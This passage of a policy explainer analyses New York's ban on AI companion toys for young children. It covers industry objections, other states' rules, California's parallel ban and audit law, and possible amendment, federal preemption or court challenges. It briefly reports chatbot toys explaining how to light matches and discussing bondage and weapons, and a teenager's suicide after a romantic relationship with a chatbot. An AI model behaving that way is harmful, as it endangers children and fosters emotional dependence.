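The toy industry mainly argues that New York should study the toys without banning them. Other business groups have asked for privacy or safety rules. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the ban, and Hochul does not appear to have agreed to any changes when she signed it. But the law could still change in several ways before it expires in 2032.

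### What does the toy industry want instead?

The Toy Association, which represents toy manufacturers, responded to the signing by saying it opposes moratoriums and supports a study approach to children's safety, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). The association has also been writing safety guidelines for toys with AI since at least March, when its *AI in Toys* (2026) described them as rigorous but voluntary.

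Both the association and Gounardes want research, but they disagree about whether companies should sell the toys in the meantime, and so about who takes the risk. If the toys turn out to be harmless, toymakers will have lost five years of sales in New York, and some children will have missed a toy they would have enjoyed. If the toys do lasting damage, a study without a ban would mean learning this from children who had already been harmed. The bill could have included both a ban and a state study, but lawmakers cut the study.

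A ban could also get in the way of research in New York, though researchers can still follow children in other states.

A bigger problem is that the law has no exemption for toys that pass a safety test and gives no agency the power to grant one. Gounardes said companies had not yet proved their toys safe, but a company that does so in 2028 still can't sell a companion toy in New York until 2032. This gives companies less reason to build safer ones.

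The association also argues that toys are already heavily regulated, telling NPR in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that responsible manufacturers' toys must meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests, including the federal law on children's online privacy. It advised parents to buy only from reputable companies. But those standards don't limit what a chatbot can say, and a company's good reputation is not much protection either. Miko told NPR that its robots process all visual data on the device and never send it to the cloud, and that parents can cover the camera with a shutter. Less than three months later, two senators revealed that the robots' spoken replies were on a public website. Miko's claim about visual data may well have been true, but keeping that data on the device would not have protected those conversations.

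The Toy Association has praised federal regulators for accepting toys that delete a voice recording promptly after recognizing the child's request. That is enough for a doll that only has to recognize "sing a song", but a toy that acts as a continuing friend has to remember something about the child even after it deletes the audio.

### Would safety rules work better than a ban?

Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, told City & State in March that New York should start with a general data privacy law, which narrower proposals on games and toys could then build on. That order makes sense in principle because apps and toys collect much of the same data. But a privacy law wouldn't stop an AI teddy bear from explaining how to light a match. New York also had no such law when she said this, and waiting for one could have taken years.

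The Business Council of New York State argued in May that the wider chatbot bill, which became the October law, had too broad a definition and would "effectively ban minors" from useful online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That objection is much weaker against the toy ban, which does not cover homework programs or ordinary chatbots.

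Many other states have chosen rules instead of a ban. By June 2026, at least ten had passed laws that year on companion chatbots or similar technology, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026). Oregon's law requires chatbots to remind users to take a break every three hours, and forbids them from simulating emotional dependence or using rewards to keep people engaged. Washington's requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI. These reminders might help a teenager, but a three-year-old probably wouldn't understand what it means when a toy bear says it is an AI.

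In February 2026, a bipartisan group of Maryland legislators proposed requiring manufacturers to carry out child safety assessments before selling new AI toys in the state, according to Mondaq's *Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act*. Pluribus News reported in June that the bill had died.

Maryland's approach has an advantage over New York's because a company with a good toy could sell it. Maryland's would also have covered almost any toy that uses machine learning, including one that answers questions about dinosaurs and never acts as a friend. But it is hard to decide what a toy must do to pass an assessment. An assessor can check whether a toy explains how to use matches, but nobody yet has a test for whether two years with a robot friend will leave a child worse at making human friends. If the manufacturer does the assessment, parents also have to trust the company's judgment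 of its own product.

Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that in December advocates were urging more states to ban the toys, arguing that companies can't be trusted to decide what is safe for children. Jo Frost, chief advisor to Alliance 4 Children, told Giella that children "must never be the testing ground" for such technology, and hoped other states would copy New York.

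R.J. Cross of U.S. PIRG takes a milder view, welcoming the ban as a pause but remaining open to toys that really are educational. The law already partly allows for this, since a toy that teaches spelling but isn't designed to act like the child's friend is probably legal.

### What happened to California's ban?

Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced California's SB 867 on 5 January 2026, two months before Gounardes announced his bill. The California Senate passed Padilla's bill 39–0 in May and the Assembly passed it 74–1 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes with no votes against, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill into law on 10 September.

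The bill covered toys for children under 18 when it first passed the Senate. The Assembly's amendments in August lowered the limit to under 16. The release on the final vote from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, gives the limit as 16 in two places but still gives it as 18 in another.

Padilla argued that parents rely on safety laws for toys, and that the state needed a pause to extend those laws to the chatbots inside them. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also described the pause as time to get safety standards right. The case put to a California State Assembly committee included the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and a warning that companies were now putting the same technology into toys. His death is a good reason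 to worry about companion chatbots, but it is weaker evidence about toys, because he was a teenager using an app and most of these toys are for much younger children.

The California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California opposed the bill, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. Retailers had an obvious reason to object because the ban covers stocking the toys as well as selling them. The opponents persuaded few people, and the bill received only one vote against it on the Assembly floor. The toy ban was one of 13 laws to protect children from technology that Newsom signed on the same day (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

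The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), differs from New York's in several ways:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 12 and under | Under 16 |
| Start | 22 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| End | 22 February 2032 | 1 January 2031 |
| What makes it a toy | The manufacturer designed or intended it for children's play | A company designed, marketed or manufactured it for children's play |
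| What makes the chatbot a companion | Its design simulates a lasting relationship through three listed behaviors | It gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship |
| Smart speakers | No specific exemption | Exempt if they sustain no relationship and are unlikely to provoke emotional responses |

The definition of a companion may matter most. In New York, a company might escape the ban by removing unprompted questions about a child's feelings. California's definition doesn't mention such questions, so the same toy could still be illegal there if it can keep up a relationship with the child. A company that wants to sell one version of its toy across the country would have to make it legal in California, so California's definition may change the toys in New York shops more than New York's does.

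California adopted both a ban and rules. On the same day, Newsom signed SB 1119, which makes operators of companion chatbots assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it the only American law to require both. The law also sets default limits on how long a child can chat. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

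The audits could give California a replacement for its toy ban. By 2031, auditors will have years of practice on chatbots in apps and could then start auditing toys. New York's ban has no equivalent requirement for toymakers.

Pluribus News reported in June that a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill on AI toys. The bill does not appear to have become law, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

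### Did Hochul agree to change the law when she signed it?

Hochul and the legislature apparently have not agreed to a chapter amendment changing the toy ban. Hughes doesn't mention one in his report on the signing, and neither does other coverage. Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, rumors of changes had reached the New York Law Journal, and Bloomberg Government reported the revised deal on the day she signed. An unreported agreement on the toy ban is still possible, because reporters might not cover a small correction.

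Whether lawmakers will amend the law should be clear by spring, when the usual season for chapter amendments ends. They could clarify whether an ordinary shop counts as an operator, restore the study, or renumber the article so that it no longer clashes with the October law. They could also exempt toys that pass an independent test, although this would be a much bigger change than a correction.

### Can lawmakers repeal or renew it?

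The legislature could still change or repeal the law with an ordinary bill. Repeal looks unlikely soon, because the legislature passed the ban recently and little organized opposition has appeared in public.

The ban expires unless lawmakers renew it. This will help opponents, who only have to delay a renewal that supporters must get through both houses. The legislators and governor elected in November 2030 will decide. California's ban expires soon after that election, nearly 14 months before New York's, so New York can see what happens when the toys return to shops there.

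Lawmakers could also change the ban without mentioning toys, because it borrows definitions from other laws. If the legislature rewrites section 1700 to cover more chatbots, the toy ban will probably expand with it. Congress could affect the ban too, because the final text on the New York State Senate's site refers to the federal definition of a children's toy "or any successor provision". That definition is in a law about plastic softeners, and changing it could alter which products count as toys under New York's ban.

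### Could the federal government override it?

Congress could pass a law that overrides (preempts) state rules on AI. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, asking Congress to avoid a patchwork of state rules. According to The Toy Association's summary, the framework would also strengthen protections for minors and let states address local concerns. A law along those lines might well spare the toy ban, depending on its wording.

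In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the same order, however, the administration's proposal for preemption should not cover state child safety laws. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

Political pressure for federal preemption continues. In late September, leading AI executives met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, WilmerHale reports. But AI toys are awkward to defend in Congress, and the largest AI companies have much more to gain from overriding laws such as the RAISE Act than the toy ban.

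Existing federal law gives toymakers a less promising way to challenge the ban. Federal product safety law generally stops a state from setting a different standard for a risk that a federal standard already covers, but no federal standard covers what a toy says to a child, so the ban doesn't conflict with one on that point. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could try to write one, but its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, told the industry at Toy Fair that the agency was withdrawing "fear-based rulemakings" and wanted rules based on science (*Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He left room for intervention where evidence shows it would improve safety. With so little evidence on how AI toys affect children's development, a federal rule on toys that act as friends seems unlikely soon.

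### Could a court strike it down?

A court could still change the law, but only if someone sues. On 26 November, The Dispute Index listed as unknown whether any toy company or industry group would challenge it, and no one appears to have sued by early December. No company has publicly set out its legal grounds either, so the grounds below are a guess at the likely ones.

Free speech is probably the best argument against the law. In 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech, and it was unpersuaded by studies that showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. A toymaker could argue that New York has even less evidence, since U.S. PIRG and other critics of the toys admit that long-term research barely exists. It could add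 that the ban depends partly on what a toy talks about, such as feelings and personal matters, and that courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its subject.

New York would reply that it is regulating how a product works. Nobody at the company wrote the bear's replies, so it is unclear whose speech they are. The law is unsettled. In May 2025 the federal judge in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. If courts eventually decide that it is, the ban will be harder to defend.

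A company could also argue that the law is too vague. The term "emotion-based questions" is imprecise, and a toymaker facing $15,000 a day in penalties has a fair complaint if it can't tell whether its robot asks them. This argument would work better for a borderline toy than for one advertised as a child's best friend.

An argument based on interstate commerce looks weaker. The ban applies equally to toys made in New York and elsewhere, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's restrictions on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

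Cost may keep the toymakers out of court anyway. Many are small, and winning in New York would not put their toys back on Amazon. A company that does sue has a reason to begin in California, where the ban takes effect first. A California ruling would not bind New York's courts, but their judges would read it.
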